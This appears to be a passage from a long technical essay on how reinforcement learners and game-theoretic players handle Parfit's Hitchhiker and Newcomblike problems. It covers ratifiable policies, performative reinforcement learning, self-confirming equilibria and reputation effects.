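The comparison with the coin works if the agent chooses between *commitments*. It can hold either one in any round, and the reward that follows tests it just as a toss tests a bet. Committing to pay brings −100 and committing to refuse brings −1,000, so a few rounds of each would show that committing to pay is better. But Leong's agent chooses between *actions in town*, and a night in the desert doesn't test either action. The agent would have to start treating its own plans as things to try out, which standard learning rules don't do.

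Leong's reply also identifies a real difference between the coin bet and the driver. The coin lands the same way whatever the bettor does, so someone who bets only on tails can still see whether heads would have won. The driver treats payers and refusers differently, so an agent that has only planned to pay has never seen how he treats refusers. To find out, it has to plan to refuse and accept being left in the desert for the night.

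The objection that the agent is broken is partly right. An agent that loses 1,000 every night for years and never reconsiders a plan to try something once is badly designed, and Leong's own repair changes the agent. But the same design works well with an indifferent driver, even one who seldom passes, and an engineer who tested it only with such a driver would find no fault. A redesigned agent can leave the desert, but if the driver never errs, the problem itself prevents any agent from refusing to pay in town and observing the result.

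### Randomised commitments

The thread also contains a proposal for a better agent. The agent starts with a probability of committing to pay, strictly between 0 and 1, based on its expectations and the payoffs. Before each round it draws a commitment at random with that probability, early enough for the driver to predict from it. After the round it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability on the new evidence, then draws again. The agent never becomes completely certain, so according to the proposal it can't get stuck and ends up with the best probability for the driver it is facing.

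The proposal takes its idea from Stuart Armstrong's *ACDT*, a modified version of causal decision theory. A causal agent represents its situation as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Armstrong's agent can add arrows that don't stand for ordinary causal influence, and it tries to find out which graph fits its world. In the hitchhiker case, such an arrow would run from the choice in town to the driver's earlier decision. Armstrong concedes that the theory is inelegant, but thinks that it is simple to specify and that it draws attention to the important question of how the agent works out the graph. The proposal in the thread leaves out the graphs and adjusts only the probability of each commitment.

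It avoids the trap, as Leong's rule does, because each commitment lapses after one round. It also lets the agent learn from the nights in the desert. If the agent commits to paying in half the rounds and to refusing in the rest, it averages −550 per round with a perfect driver. As it learns that commitments to pay bring −100 and commitments to refuse bring −1,000, it can raise the share of commitments to pay to 90 percent, for an average of −190, and then to 99 percent, for an average of −109.

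Never being certain conflicts somewhat with reaching the best percentage, because the best percentage is nearly always 0 or 100. If the driver reads the commitment itself, the average reward is linear in the share of commitments to pay, so the best share is either 0 or 100 percent. It is 100 percent if the driver is right more than 10/19 of the time.

A similar pattern appears in a test that Aryal and colleagues ran on Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that reads only the probabilities in the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability *p* and the predictor's accuracy is *q*, it predicts one-boxing with probability

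*p*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *q*)

At *q* = 1 this is *p*, and at *q* = 0.5 the prediction is a coin toss, independent of the policy. With the payoffs in the test, taking one box was the best policy when the accuracy was above 0.55, and taking both was best below that. The agent found the best policy in each case. But it knew all the rewards from the start, so the test doesn't show that an agent could discover them by trying out commitments.

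If the driver gives lifts by the same formula, with paying in the place of one-boxing, a mixture can sometimes do best. The average reward per round is then

−1,000(1 − *r*) − 100*pr*

where *p* is the probability of paying and *r* is the probability of a lift. Always paying is best if the driver's accuracy is above about 52.9 percent, and always refusing is best if it is below about 52.4 percent. Only in the narrow gap between them should the traveller randomise.

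So with any reasonably good driver, an agent that insists on some randomness earns slightly less than the best possible reward. With a perfect driver, its average reward per round falls by 9 for every percentage point of rounds in which it commits to refusing. The randomness may still be worthwhile. Suppose the driver retires and his replacement takes everyone to town. An agent that has settled on paying every time will never notice, and will go on paying 100 for a lift it could have had for free. An agent that still commits to refusing in 1 percent of rounds will be taken to town in one of them, usually within the first hundred rounds or so, and will ride for free.

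Like Leong's agent, though, the randomising agent never sees itself refuse to pay in town when it faces the original driver, so its belief about the police remains untested.

The proposal also includes the caveat that it works only when the actions and outcomes are few enough to go through. The hitchhiker game has two commitments to compare. An agent with two possible actions in each of 20 states would have 1,048,576 complete sets of commitments, and it would need at least one round with each to learn its reward.

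## What learning action by action converges to

Leong's agent gets stuck because it holds on to a plan. Most learning programs make no plans and choose afresh from their action values each time they act. If such a program draws new random numbers in every round, it avoids Leong's trap, but it can still learn behavior that gets it left in the desert.

Bell and colleagues worked out what these programs end up doing in Newcomblike decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. They started with such simple learners because engineers already know how to build them and because most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on what the car does, and only some of it depends on what other drivers expect it to do.

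### Ratifiable policies

Their analysis is based on the true value of an action, written *q*π(*a* | *s*). This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and otherwise follows its policy π, in a world that has responded to π. Suppose a traveller pays 95 percent of the time. His true value for refusing is the total reward he can expect if he refuses on this one visit, while the driver still responds to him as a man who pays 95 percent of the time.

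A policy is *strongly ratifiable* in a state if every action it ever takes there has the highest true value. Bell and colleagues borrowed the word "ratifiable" from philosophers who distinguish a decision from the act that carries it out. These philosophers hold, roughly, that a decision is rational only if the act it selects still looks best given that one has made the decision. In a learning program, the policy is the decision and each action drawn from it is an act.

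In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box earns 10 with a probability equal to the agent's own probability of taking one box, and 0 otherwise. Taking both boxes earns 5 more in either case, so it always has the higher true value. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore to always take both, which earns 5. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10.

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some much better than others. Suppose an agent and its opponent both choose *a* or *b*, the opponent draws its choice from the agent's own policy, and the agent gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* is strongly ratifiable. So is always choosing *b*, because an agent that switched to *a* once would face an opponent who still chooses *b*, and would get nothing. Choosing *a* with probability 1/3 is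 also ratifiable.

*Weak* ratifiability requires only that all the actions the policy takes in a state have the same true value. It places no condition on actions the policy never takes, so any policy that always does the same thing in a given state meets it, including always taking one box. A randomising policy can fail it even when it is the best one available. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first action always brings 1 more than the second, but both rewards fall steeply as the agent's probability of taking the first action moves away from one half. The best policy takes the first action with probability 101/200. It has to keep taking the second action, which is visibly worse, because the near-even mixture keeps both rewards high.

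### What convergence guarantees

Bell and colleagues' central theorem is that an agent that meets two conditions can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. First, the agent must become greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of its choosing an action it rates as best approaches 1. Second, if its policy settles, its action values must approach the true ones. Q-learning and two related methods meet the second condition if the agent explores infinitely often, its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the environment is *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the environment's response only slightly.

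To prove this, suppose the policy settles, and in some state the true value of one action is 10 below that of the best. The agent's estimates approach the true values, so it eventually rates this action at least 5 below the best. An agent that is becoming greedy then takes the action with a probability that falls to zero, so the action is not part of the policy on which the agent settles.

A second theorem shows that every continuous process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Holding the environment's response to any one policy fixed gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which has at least one optimal policy. Each policy can therefore be mapped to the set of policies that are optimal against the response to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to this mapping and implies that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes that policy ratifiable.

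The third result covers agents that stop exploring some actions. An agent whose estimates become accurate only for the actions it takes infinitely often may be wrong forever about the rest. The same argument then shows only that the actions it keeps taking have equal true values, so its final policy must be weakly ratifiable. This rules out very little, since every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable.

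Both convergence theorems apply only to states that the agent visits infinitely often. If it visits a state sixty times and never again, the theorems don't restrict what it would do there. This gap is harmless in most of reinforcement learning, where behaviour in a state the agent never reaches can't affect its reward, but the hitchhiker's reward can depend on what it would do in such a state.

### Learners that never settle

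None of this guarantees that a learner settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues' first example is *Death in Damascus*, a puzzle due to Gibbard and Harper (1976). Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will go to the city it predicted. If survival is worth 10 and Death predicts each city with the probability that the man chooses it, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy. An epsilon-greedy agent always gives one action nearly all the probability, so it can never settle on a coin toss. When it favours Damascus, it finds Death there and comes to prefer Aleppo, where the same thing happens.

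A *softmax* agent can mix more evenly. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(*Q*(*a*)/β)

where *Q*(*a*) is its estimate for the action and β is a positive number called the temperature. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 9, it takes the better one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at 0.1. Lowering the temperature slowly makes the agent greedy in the limit while still allowing it to mix between actions whose estimates are nearly equal.

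Even so, Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, in which a slowly cooling softmax agent almost surely never converges. It has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy takes each a third of the time. Near that policy, the reward for an action rises steeply with the agent's probability of taking it. If one action becomes slightly more likely by chance, its reward rises, so the agent takes it even more often. The proof uses the differences between the agent's estimates of the actions' rewards. Near the even mixture, these differences grow on average, and randomness in the rewards keeps them from staying at exactly zero. The differences therefore almost surely don't shrink to zero, which they would have to do for the agent to settle on the even mixture.

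The experiments were more encouraging for softmax. Bell and colleagues changed Death in Damascus so that meeting Death in Aleppo still brings 5. The only ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is also the best policy and averages about 6.67. They set the temperature in round *n* to *n* to the power −α, so a larger α means faster cooling, and counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. They made 20,000 runs at each of a range of cooling rates, and 510,000 at each of the closely spaced rates between 0.5 and 0.55. With slow cooling, the agent converged reliably. The curve of success against α has a kink at 0.5, which they believe is real but do not explain.

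The cut-off of 5.5 detects agents that cool too fast and settle on going to Aleppo every time, for a reward of 5. Such an agent would now get 10 by going to Damascus, since Death is always in Aleppo, but it has stopped trying Damascus because it learned earlier to expect a low reward there.

In their other experiment, a softmax agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies its probabilities. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays the same move always draws, and its average of 0 is the best possible. But paper beats an opponent who plays rock, so a learner moves from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy.

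Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game. They couldn't prove it, and their evidence is a plot of five runs. They also conjecture that epsilon-greedy agents don't even settle into taking each action a stable share of the time. In five runs with epsilon at 0.01, the agents kept switching between actions and stayed longer with each one as time went on.

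If an agent settles into stable shares in a problem with one state and its exploration dies away, all the actions that keep a positive share must provably be equally good when the agent always takes them. In the altered Damascus problem, always staying brings 0 and always fleeing to Aleppo brings 5, so these can't both keep a positive share. An epsilon-greedy agent whose exploration shrinks but never stops can therefore have stable shares there only if it goes to Aleppo almost every time. It would average about 5, well below what the reliable softmax agents achieve.

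### Three kinds of driver

Bell and colleagues don't discuss Parfit's Hitchhiker, but it is easy to describe in their terms. The states are the desert and the town, where the agent pays with probability *p*. What remains is to specify how the driver uses his knowledge of the agent. Three natural answers give three different problems:

| Driver | When he gives a lift | Average reward per round | Best policy |
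|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | With probability *p* | −1,000 + 1,000*p* − 100*p*² | Always pay, for −100 |
| Threshold | Whenever *p* is at least 0.9 | −100*p* if *p* is at least 0.9, otherwise −1,000 | Pay 90 percent of the time, for −90 |
| Clairvoyant | In exactly those rounds when the agent would pay | −1,000 + 900*p* | Always pay, for −100 |

The matching driver knows only the agent's probabilities, so the agent reaches town with probability *p* and pays there with probability *p*, which gives the squared term. The average reward rises all the way from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, so the agent should always pay.

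In town, paying has a true value of −100 and refusing has a true value of 0, whatever *p* is. If later rounds count, they add the same amount to both, because the driver responds to the policy, which a single act doesn't change. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to refuse every time, which is the worst policy in the game.

An epsilon-greedy learner quickly comes to prefer refusing. The agent that wrongly fears the police, again with epsilon at 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.5, at first prefers paying and averages about −140. Three refusals are enough to change its preference, as they were with the driver who takes everyone, and here they take about 63 rounds. The driver then picks the agent up in only 5 percent of rounds, and the agent's average falls to about −950.

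The agent's average reward on days when it reaches town has improved from −95 to −5. It has learned nothing false, but its action values don't reflect the extra nights in the desert.

### Exploration squared

Once the agent prefers to refuse, it pays only when it explores. To pay the matching driver, it has to get a lift, which happens with probability epsilon, and then explore, which also happens with probability epsilon, so it pays in a given round with probability epsilon squared. With epsilon at 0.05, that is about once in 400 rounds, compared with once in 20 if the driver took everyone.

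The difference becomes critical when exploration shrinks over time. A common schedule sets epsilon to 1/*t* in round *t*. With an indifferent driver, the expected number of trials is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit, so the agent explores infinitely often. With the matching driver, this sum gives the expected number of *visits to town* by an agent that prefers to refuse. It is about 7.5 in the first thousand rounds and 14.4 in the first million, and the agent almost surely keeps coming back forever. But the expected number of payments is

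1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Here π is the number 3.14159…, not a policy. Because the sum is finite, the agent almost surely pays only finitely many times. After round 100, the chance that it ever pays again is less than 1 percent.

So the agent visits the town infinitely often but explores there only finitely often. Its estimate of the value of paying need not become accurate, and only the weaker theorem applies. With the usual payoffs this makes no difference, since refusing is better once the agent is in town, but it matters if the agent wrongly believes that refusing is better.

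Suppose refusing brings the police and costs 500, and the agent knows this, but it believes that paying will cost 700 because the cash machine will swallow its card. Paying actually costs 100, so it is the better action in town as well as the better policy. A single payment would raise the agent's estimate for paying to −400, and it would then stop refusing. If the agent hasn't made that payment by round 100, it probably never will.

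The squaring affects only how often the agent tries paying. An agent that prefers to pay is in town nearly every day, so it tries refusing at almost the full rate epsilon and easily learns that refusing is cheaper. Once it prefers to refuse, it rarely tries paying and so learns little about it.

Lowering epsilon more slowly solves this problem. If epsilon is 1/√*t*, its square is 1/*t*, and the payments never stop. Epsilon can also depend on the number of visits instead of the number of rounds. If the agent pays with probability 1/*n* on visit number *n*, it waits *n* rounds on average for that visit, but the visit always comes, and the expected number of payments grows without limit. In the first million rounds, there are only about 1,400 visits and eight payments. Both schedules satisfy the conditions of the central theorem, but with the original payoffs the theorem implies that the agent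 will learn to refuse.

### A driver with a threshold

The threshold driver gives a lift only to agents who pay at least 90 percent of the time. The best policy is to pay exactly 90 percent of the time and ride free otherwise. If the driver required *more* than 90 percent, there would be no best policy, since 90.1 percent would do better than 91, and 90.01 better still. Bell and colleagues mostly exclude such jumps in the driver's response by assuming continuity. They point out that even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code many times, and that the chance of such an estimate passing a threshold changes gradually with *p*.

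If the jump is sharp, a learner can lose all access to the town. The agent with epsilon at 0.05 starts by paying 95 percent of the time, so it gets a lift every round. After about 60 rounds it has refused three times and begins to prefer refusing. It would now pay only 5 percent of the time, so the driver never stops for it again. Its estimates stay at −100 for paying and −62.5 for refusing, and it loses 1,000 every round from then on.

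An agent that starts out preferring to refuse never reaches the town. Its estimates can be any numbers, as long as the one for refusing is higher. The convergence theorems don't apply to its behaviour in town, because it visits the town finitely often or never.

More exploration doesn't bring the lifts back. An epsilon-greedy agent that prefers to refuse would have to explore 90 percent of the time to get a lift, and would then hardly be following its estimates. Exploration can also keep an agent that prefers to pay from getting a lift. With epsilon at 0.2, it pays only 80 percent of the time, so the driver leaves it behind. If epsilon is 1/*t*, such an agent gets its first lift in round 10, when epsilon has fallen to 0.1. By about round 200 it can expect to have refused three times, and then it starts to prefer refusing and never switches back.

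### A driver who foresees the draw

The clairvoyant driver does not fit Bell and colleagues' model, because he responds to the action the agent actually draws and not just to its probabilities. They note that a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor foresees the action itself can be written as an ordinary Markov decision process. The hitchhiker's problem can be too, if the agent commits in the desert to paying or not paying, and any standard learner then soon learns to pay.

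A learner that estimates the value of each action in town only ever sees itself pay there. Its estimate for paying becomes accurate, but its estimate for refusing stays at its initial value. The learner permanently prefers to pay if that initial value is below −100, and to refuse if it is above −100.

The agent that wrongly fears the police does well because it starts with an estimate of −500. It averages −145 with epsilon at 0.05, and its average approaches the best possible −100 if epsilon shrinks to zero. An agent that starts with the correct estimate of 0 averages −955. Game theorists call a situation that rests on such untested beliefs a self-confirming equilibrium.

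Programmers often give a learner high initial estimates so that it tries every action. But an agent that starts out expecting +50 from refusing plans to refuse nearly every time. The clairvoyant driver foresees each refusal and leaves the agent behind, so it never gets the disappointing result that would correct its estimate.

A single draw decides both whether the agent gets a lift and whether it pays, so the exploration rate is not squared here. An agent that prefers to refuse pays at the full rate epsilon, and with epsilon at 1/*t* it pays infinitely often. The agent that feared for its card would therefore discover its mistake, but it would not learn from paying that refusing keeps it in the desert.

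### Performative reinforcement learning

Bell and colleagues left open whether their results on stable shares extend to problems with more than one state, and why convergence was so slow in such simple problems. They also suggested studying agents with imperfect memory, looking for narrower classes of problem in which standard learners do well, and extending the analysis to other kinds of learner, such as policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that appears to increase the reward.

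*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one generalisation of Newcomblike processes, called extended environments, which can run a copy of the agent and respond to what the copy does. In that framework's terms, the environment in a Newcomblike process may depend on how the agent would act if only its latest observation were different. An extended environment can depend on how the agent would act after any alternative history, such as one in which it had received no rewards. For example, the driver could decide whether to offer a ride based on how the traveller would behave after a lifetime of free rides.

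Most of the later work, though, is called *performative reinforcement learning*. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced this framework for policies that change their own environment, and it distinguishes two goals. A policy is *performatively stable* if no other policy would do better in the environment that it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it gets the most reward once the environment has responded to it. Stability is close to strong ratifiability, except that a stable policy may do anything in states it never reaches.

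They show with a small example that the two goals can differ. An agent takes action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εθ for *a* and 1/2 + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small positive number. Always taking *b* is stable and brings 1/2 per step. Taking *a* with probability 1/4 brings 1/2 + ε/8 per step on average, because sometimes taking the worse action raises the reward for the better one.

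In the hitchhiker game the two goals are much further apart. With the matching driver, any policy that sometimes pays gets some lifts, but someone who received the same lifts and refused to pay would do better, so the only stable policy is to always refuse. With the threshold driver, every policy that pays less than 90 percent of the time is stable, because the driver has already decided not to stop and what the agent would do in town makes no difference. Any policy that gets a lift is unstable. The stable policies all average −1,000.

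Mandal and colleagues study *repeated retraining*, in which the learner deploys a policy, waits for the environment to respond, computes the best policy for the changed environment, deploys that one, and so on. They prove that this converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner adds a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty must be strong in proportion to how sharply the environment responds.

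The hitchhiker doesn't meet their smoothness condition, which compares policies by how often they lead to each state and action. Two agents that hardly ever reach town are almost identical by this measure, even if one would always pay there and the other never would. Their method also treats an agent as tossing a fair coin in any state it doesn't reach. Without the penalty, a retrained traveller facing the matching driver would therefore alternate between refusing to pay and tossing a coin. When it refuses, the driver leaves it in the desert, and because it no longer reaches town, its choice there becomes a coin toss. That gets it a lift half the time, and the best response to those lifts is to refuse again. Its average reward would switch between −1,000 and −525.

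*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) proves that when several agents with suitably aligned interests learn independently by ordinary policy-gradient methods, they approach the same kind of stable equilibrium, up to some error. The size of the error depends on how strongly the environment responds.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an ordinary gradient leaves out the effect of *p*, the agent's probability of paying, on its chance of getting a lift. Let *r* be the probability of a lift, so that the average reward is −1,000(1 − *r*) − 100*rp*. If the agent treats *r* as fixed, the slope of its average reward with respect to *p* is −100*r*, and it concludes that it should pay less often. With the matching driver, *r* = *p*, so raising *p* also raises *r*, which adds 1,000 − 100*p* to the slope. At *p* = 0.95, the full slope is −95 + 905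 = +810, so the agent should pay more often.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing parts in general, adding two terms to the ordinary gradient for how the rewards and the transition probabilities change with the policy. In its experiments, the resulting algorithm earned clearly more reward than two methods that aim for stability. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this suggests, because it allows a remaining error of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An extra reward of 1 in every step would be worth that much, which is a lot if rewards only range from −1 to 1. The method also needs to know how the transition probabilities vary with the policy. A traveller with a good model of the driver can work out that paying gets him lifts, but his action values alone don't contain that information.

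Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid needing such a model by estimating the slope from small changes to the whole policy. They prove that their method reaches a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, where "optimal" includes a bonus for randomness that must be large compared with the environment's response. They also assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. A traveller who always refuses never visits the town, so the proof doesn't cover the hitchhiker game. The threshold driver is a more basic problem for any gradient method, because the average reward is −1,000 for every *p* below 90 percent, so the slope there is zero and doesn't show which way to change *p*.

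Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness assumption and allows sudden jumps like the threshold driver's. In each state, the agent shifts probability towards actions with higher values, faster in states it visits often. It ends up with a mixture of the policies it has tried, and picks one at random for each run. Mandal proves that this always leads to *local stability*, meaning that the agent has almost nothing to gain from changing its actions when each state is weighted by how often the agent currently visits it.

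For the traveller with the matching driver, the possible gain is 100*p*² per round, because he reaches town with probability *p* and would save an average of 100*p* there by always refusing. The gain is zero only at *p* = 0, so if the guarantee holds, he ends up in the desert. With the threshold driver, the gain is zero for anyone who pays less than 90 percent of the time, because he never reaches town and a state he never visits has no weight.

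*Global stability* weights states by how often the alternative policy would visit them. The two kinds of stability coincide in the hitchhiker game, where each round contains only one choice. They can differ when an agent has to survive several stages in a row. Mandal describes a chain of choices in which one of two actions is always safe and the other can end the run. The environment picks whichever version is worse for the agent's policy. Some mixtures are locally stable in this chain, but none is globally stable.

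He also shows how much a learner loses by seeing only the rewards of actions it took and the responses to policies it deployed. In his example, one of many actions is better than the rest, but only while the agent takes it less than half the time. The learner doesn't know which action it is. With 100 actions and a shift of 0.1 in the transition probabilities, no algorithm can guarantee a small gap from global stability after about 400 runs. Unlike the traveller, this learner can try any action.

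## Untested beliefs and reputation in game theory

A traveller who wrongly fears the police can keep paying a clairvoyant driver forever without learning that he is wrong. Beliefs like his can also survive in games without a clairvoyant player, because one player's choice often determines whether another gets to move.

Suppose the driver is an ordinary person who can't read intentions. He moves first, by giving a lift or driving on, and the traveller then pays or refuses. A trip costs the driver 20 in fuel and time:

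| Outcome | Traveller | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| The driver drives on | −1,000 | 0 |
| Lift, and the traveller pays | −100 | 80 |
| Lift, and the traveller refuses | 0 | −20 |

The driver gains from stopping if he thinks the chance of payment is above 20 percent.

Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each point where someone must act is a *node*, and the nodes the players reach form the *path of play*. If the driver drives on, the hitchhiker's choice in town is off the path. A player's *strategy*, like a policy, also covers the nodes he never reaches.

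### Beliefs that nobody tests

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct at every node. The economists Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, weakened the second condition. A set of strategies σ is a *self-confirming equilibrium* if each player *i* has beliefs μᵢ such that

(a) his strategy is a best response to μᵢ, and

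(b) μᵢ is correct at every node that σ reaches with positive probability.

However often the players repeat such an equilibrium, none of them sees anything that contradicts his beliefs.

For example, suppose the town fines anyone who doesn't pay his driver, so that refusing costs the traveller 500. The traveller knows this and would pay. The driver has never heard of the fine and is sure the traveller would refuse, so he drives on. He gets 0, as he expected, and does the same the next day. He misses out on 80 a day and the traveller loses an extra 900, but neither can learn this from what happens. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the driver doesn't know about the fine and so is wrong about what the traveller would do.

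A Nash equilibrium can also leave the traveller in the desert overnight. If his strategy is to refuse to pay despite the fine, the driver's belief is correct and driving on is the driver's best response. Refusing would be foolish in town, but the strategy does the traveller no harm because he never gets there. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) discuss a similar pair of equilibria in a model of taxation. They find the self-confirming one more sensible because it requires only a mistaken belief, not a player who would harm himself.

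This overlap occurs in every two-player game, as long as everyone in the same role holds the same belief. Fudenberg and Levine's review *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) reports that every outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium is then also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. The 1993 paper had also claimed a similar result for larger games, but Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) gave a counterexample and proved a corrected version under a stricter condition.

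The outcomes can differ from those of a Nash equilibrium if people in the same role hold different beliefs. Suppose that, of the many drivers who use the road, half trust travellers and earn 80 a trip, while the other half expect a refusal and never stop. Each driver's belief fits everything he has seen. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome, because if all the drivers knew about the fine, they would all stop.

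They can also differ if the players have to learn how the rest of the world behaves. Suppose there is no fine, but the traveller believes that refusing to pay would bring the police. The driver expects payment and gives him a lift, and the traveller pays. Nobody ever sees a refusal, so the belief about the police survives. In a Nash equilibrium, the traveller would know that there is no penalty for refusing, so he would refuse, and the driver, knowing this, would drive on. The false belief leaves both of them better off, by 900 for the traveller and 80 for the driver.

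Experiments suggest that untested beliefs matter for real people. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish knowing losses, which a player could recognise from what he has seen, from unknowing losses, which he could discover only by trying something else. Responders have knowing losses when they reject low offers. The proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses.

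A false belief can also make a bad policy look good. In another of their examples, a peasant either eats his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plants it and harvests 4. A dictator then takes either 1 or all 4 of the harvest. She has committed to taking all 4 only in wartime, which is half the time, so the peasant expects to keep 1.5 on average if he plants, and he does. An econometrician studies the records, finds that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes 1, and recommends always setting high taxes. When the peasant hears of the new policy, he eats his seed corn, and revenue falls to zero. The econometrician made the same mistake as a learner who compares paying and refusing only on the days when he gets a lift.

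Fudenberg and Levine expect the dictator to discover this mistake, since she tries the policy and sees her revenue disappear. The driver who never stops gets no such evidence, and he will learn the truth only if he gives a lift he expects to lose money on.

### How much experimentation removes false beliefs

Whether a rational person would take such a risk depends on how long he has to use what he learns. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, study this with large populations of players. The players are paired at random in each period, and each sees only what happens in his own encounters. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and rule nothing out at first. Each player lives for a fixed number of periods, after which an inexperienced newcomer replaces him. In a steady state, the share of each population that uses each strategy stays the same, although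 individuals keep learning.

When players live long and have a fixed degree of patience, the steady states approach self-confirming equilibria. If the players also become very patient, only Nash equilibria remain. Impatient players leave many beliefs untested because they do whatever looks best today, while patient players are willing to give up some immediate payoff for information.

Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 90 percent chance that refusing to pay brings the police and costs him 500. Refusing once then costs him, on average, 350 more than paying. But there is also a 10 percent chance that he will discover he can save 100 on every later trip, an expected saving of 10 per trip. If he cares about later trips as much as this one, he should try refusing when he expects to make more than 35 later trips.

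This calculation assumes that drivers will keep giving him lifts, which is reasonable in a large population of strangers. But when many travellers experiment and make the same discovery, drivers start to lose money and stop giving lifts, which leaves everyone worse off than when the travellers held the false belief.

Experimentation by drivers can have the opposite effect. If the fine is real, a patient driver who expects refusals will risk 20 on a lift now and then, because a traveller who pays would be worth 80 on every later trip. He discovers that travellers pay and starts giving lifts regularly. Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) covers games like this one, with at most two moves, known payoffs and no ties between a player's own actions. It proves that the outcomes that survive among long-lived, very patient players are exactly those found by working backwards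 from the last move. The driver therefore stops if the fine is real, because the traveller would then pay, and drives on otherwise.

Patience doesn't remove every false belief, however. The paper's example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which a man accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If he drowned, the accuser got his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law deters crime if people believe the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent, because accusers will then name the real criminals. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the lawgiver didn't simply teach people that lightning strikes criminals.

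In their model, young people would test the belief about lightning by committing a few crimes, and the belief would soon disappear. Testing the belief about the river requires a false accusation, which nobody can make until someone has committed a crime. If crime is rare, an accuser who learned that lying was safe might wait a very long time to use that knowledge, so even a patient accuser has little reason to risk lying, and the belief about the river can last.

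The same thing can happen to the traveller who knows about the fine but refuses to pay because he fears that the cash machine will swallow his card. Drivers who try giving lifts learn not to, so he now reaches town only when an inexperienced driver tries it. Paying once would show him that the machine works, but his next chance to use it may be years away.

As *Learning and Equilibrium* points out, the squared exploration rate that hampered the learner with the matching driver appears here too. The two factors now come from different players, because a player who gets to move only when another experiments must then experiment himself.

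All these results assume that a player who reaches a node can take any action there, and that his opponent doesn't know in advance which one he will take. If the driver foresees refusals perfectly, the traveller can't run even the simplest experiment, refusing to pay once, however patient he is.

### A driver who knows only the record

Most real drivers have to judge a traveller by what he has done before. Suppose a different driver passes each day, knows what happened on every earlier day and can't read intentions. There is no fine, so the traveller gains nothing from paying except a better record.

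*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that a good record can be very valuable. A long-lived player faces short-lived opponents who think there is some chance, however small, that he always takes the action he would most like to commit to. If he is patient enough, his payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least close to what he could get by committing to that action.

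We can see why in a version of the hitchhiker game where both men decide at once. The driver decides whether to stop, and the traveller decides whether to leave an order with his bank to pay 100 if he gets a lift. The driver can't see the order before he decides, but everyone learns the next day whether the traveller left it. Drivers start out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that the traveller is the sort who always leaves the order.

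A driver who passes by must think the chance of an order is at most 20 percent. If there turns out to be an order, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that the traveller is the reliable sort by at least five. That probability rises from 1 percent to at least 5 percent, and after a second such day to at least 25 percent. From then on, stopping is profitable. An ordinary traveller can therefore imitate the reliable sort and spend at most two nights in the desert.

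In the original game the traveller chooses only after the driver has stopped. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may look the same to an observer. If no driver stops, a traveller who would pay and one who would refuse both spend the night in the desert, and later drivers see only that nobody stopped. If drivers believe that only reliable travellers would pay, they expect to lose 19 by giving a lift, so each one drives on and the next has no new information.

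The drivers may be wrong to believe that the ordinary traveller won't pay. If he got one lift, he would have good reason to pay, since later drivers would see the payment. But they have never seen him in town, so nothing corrects their belief.

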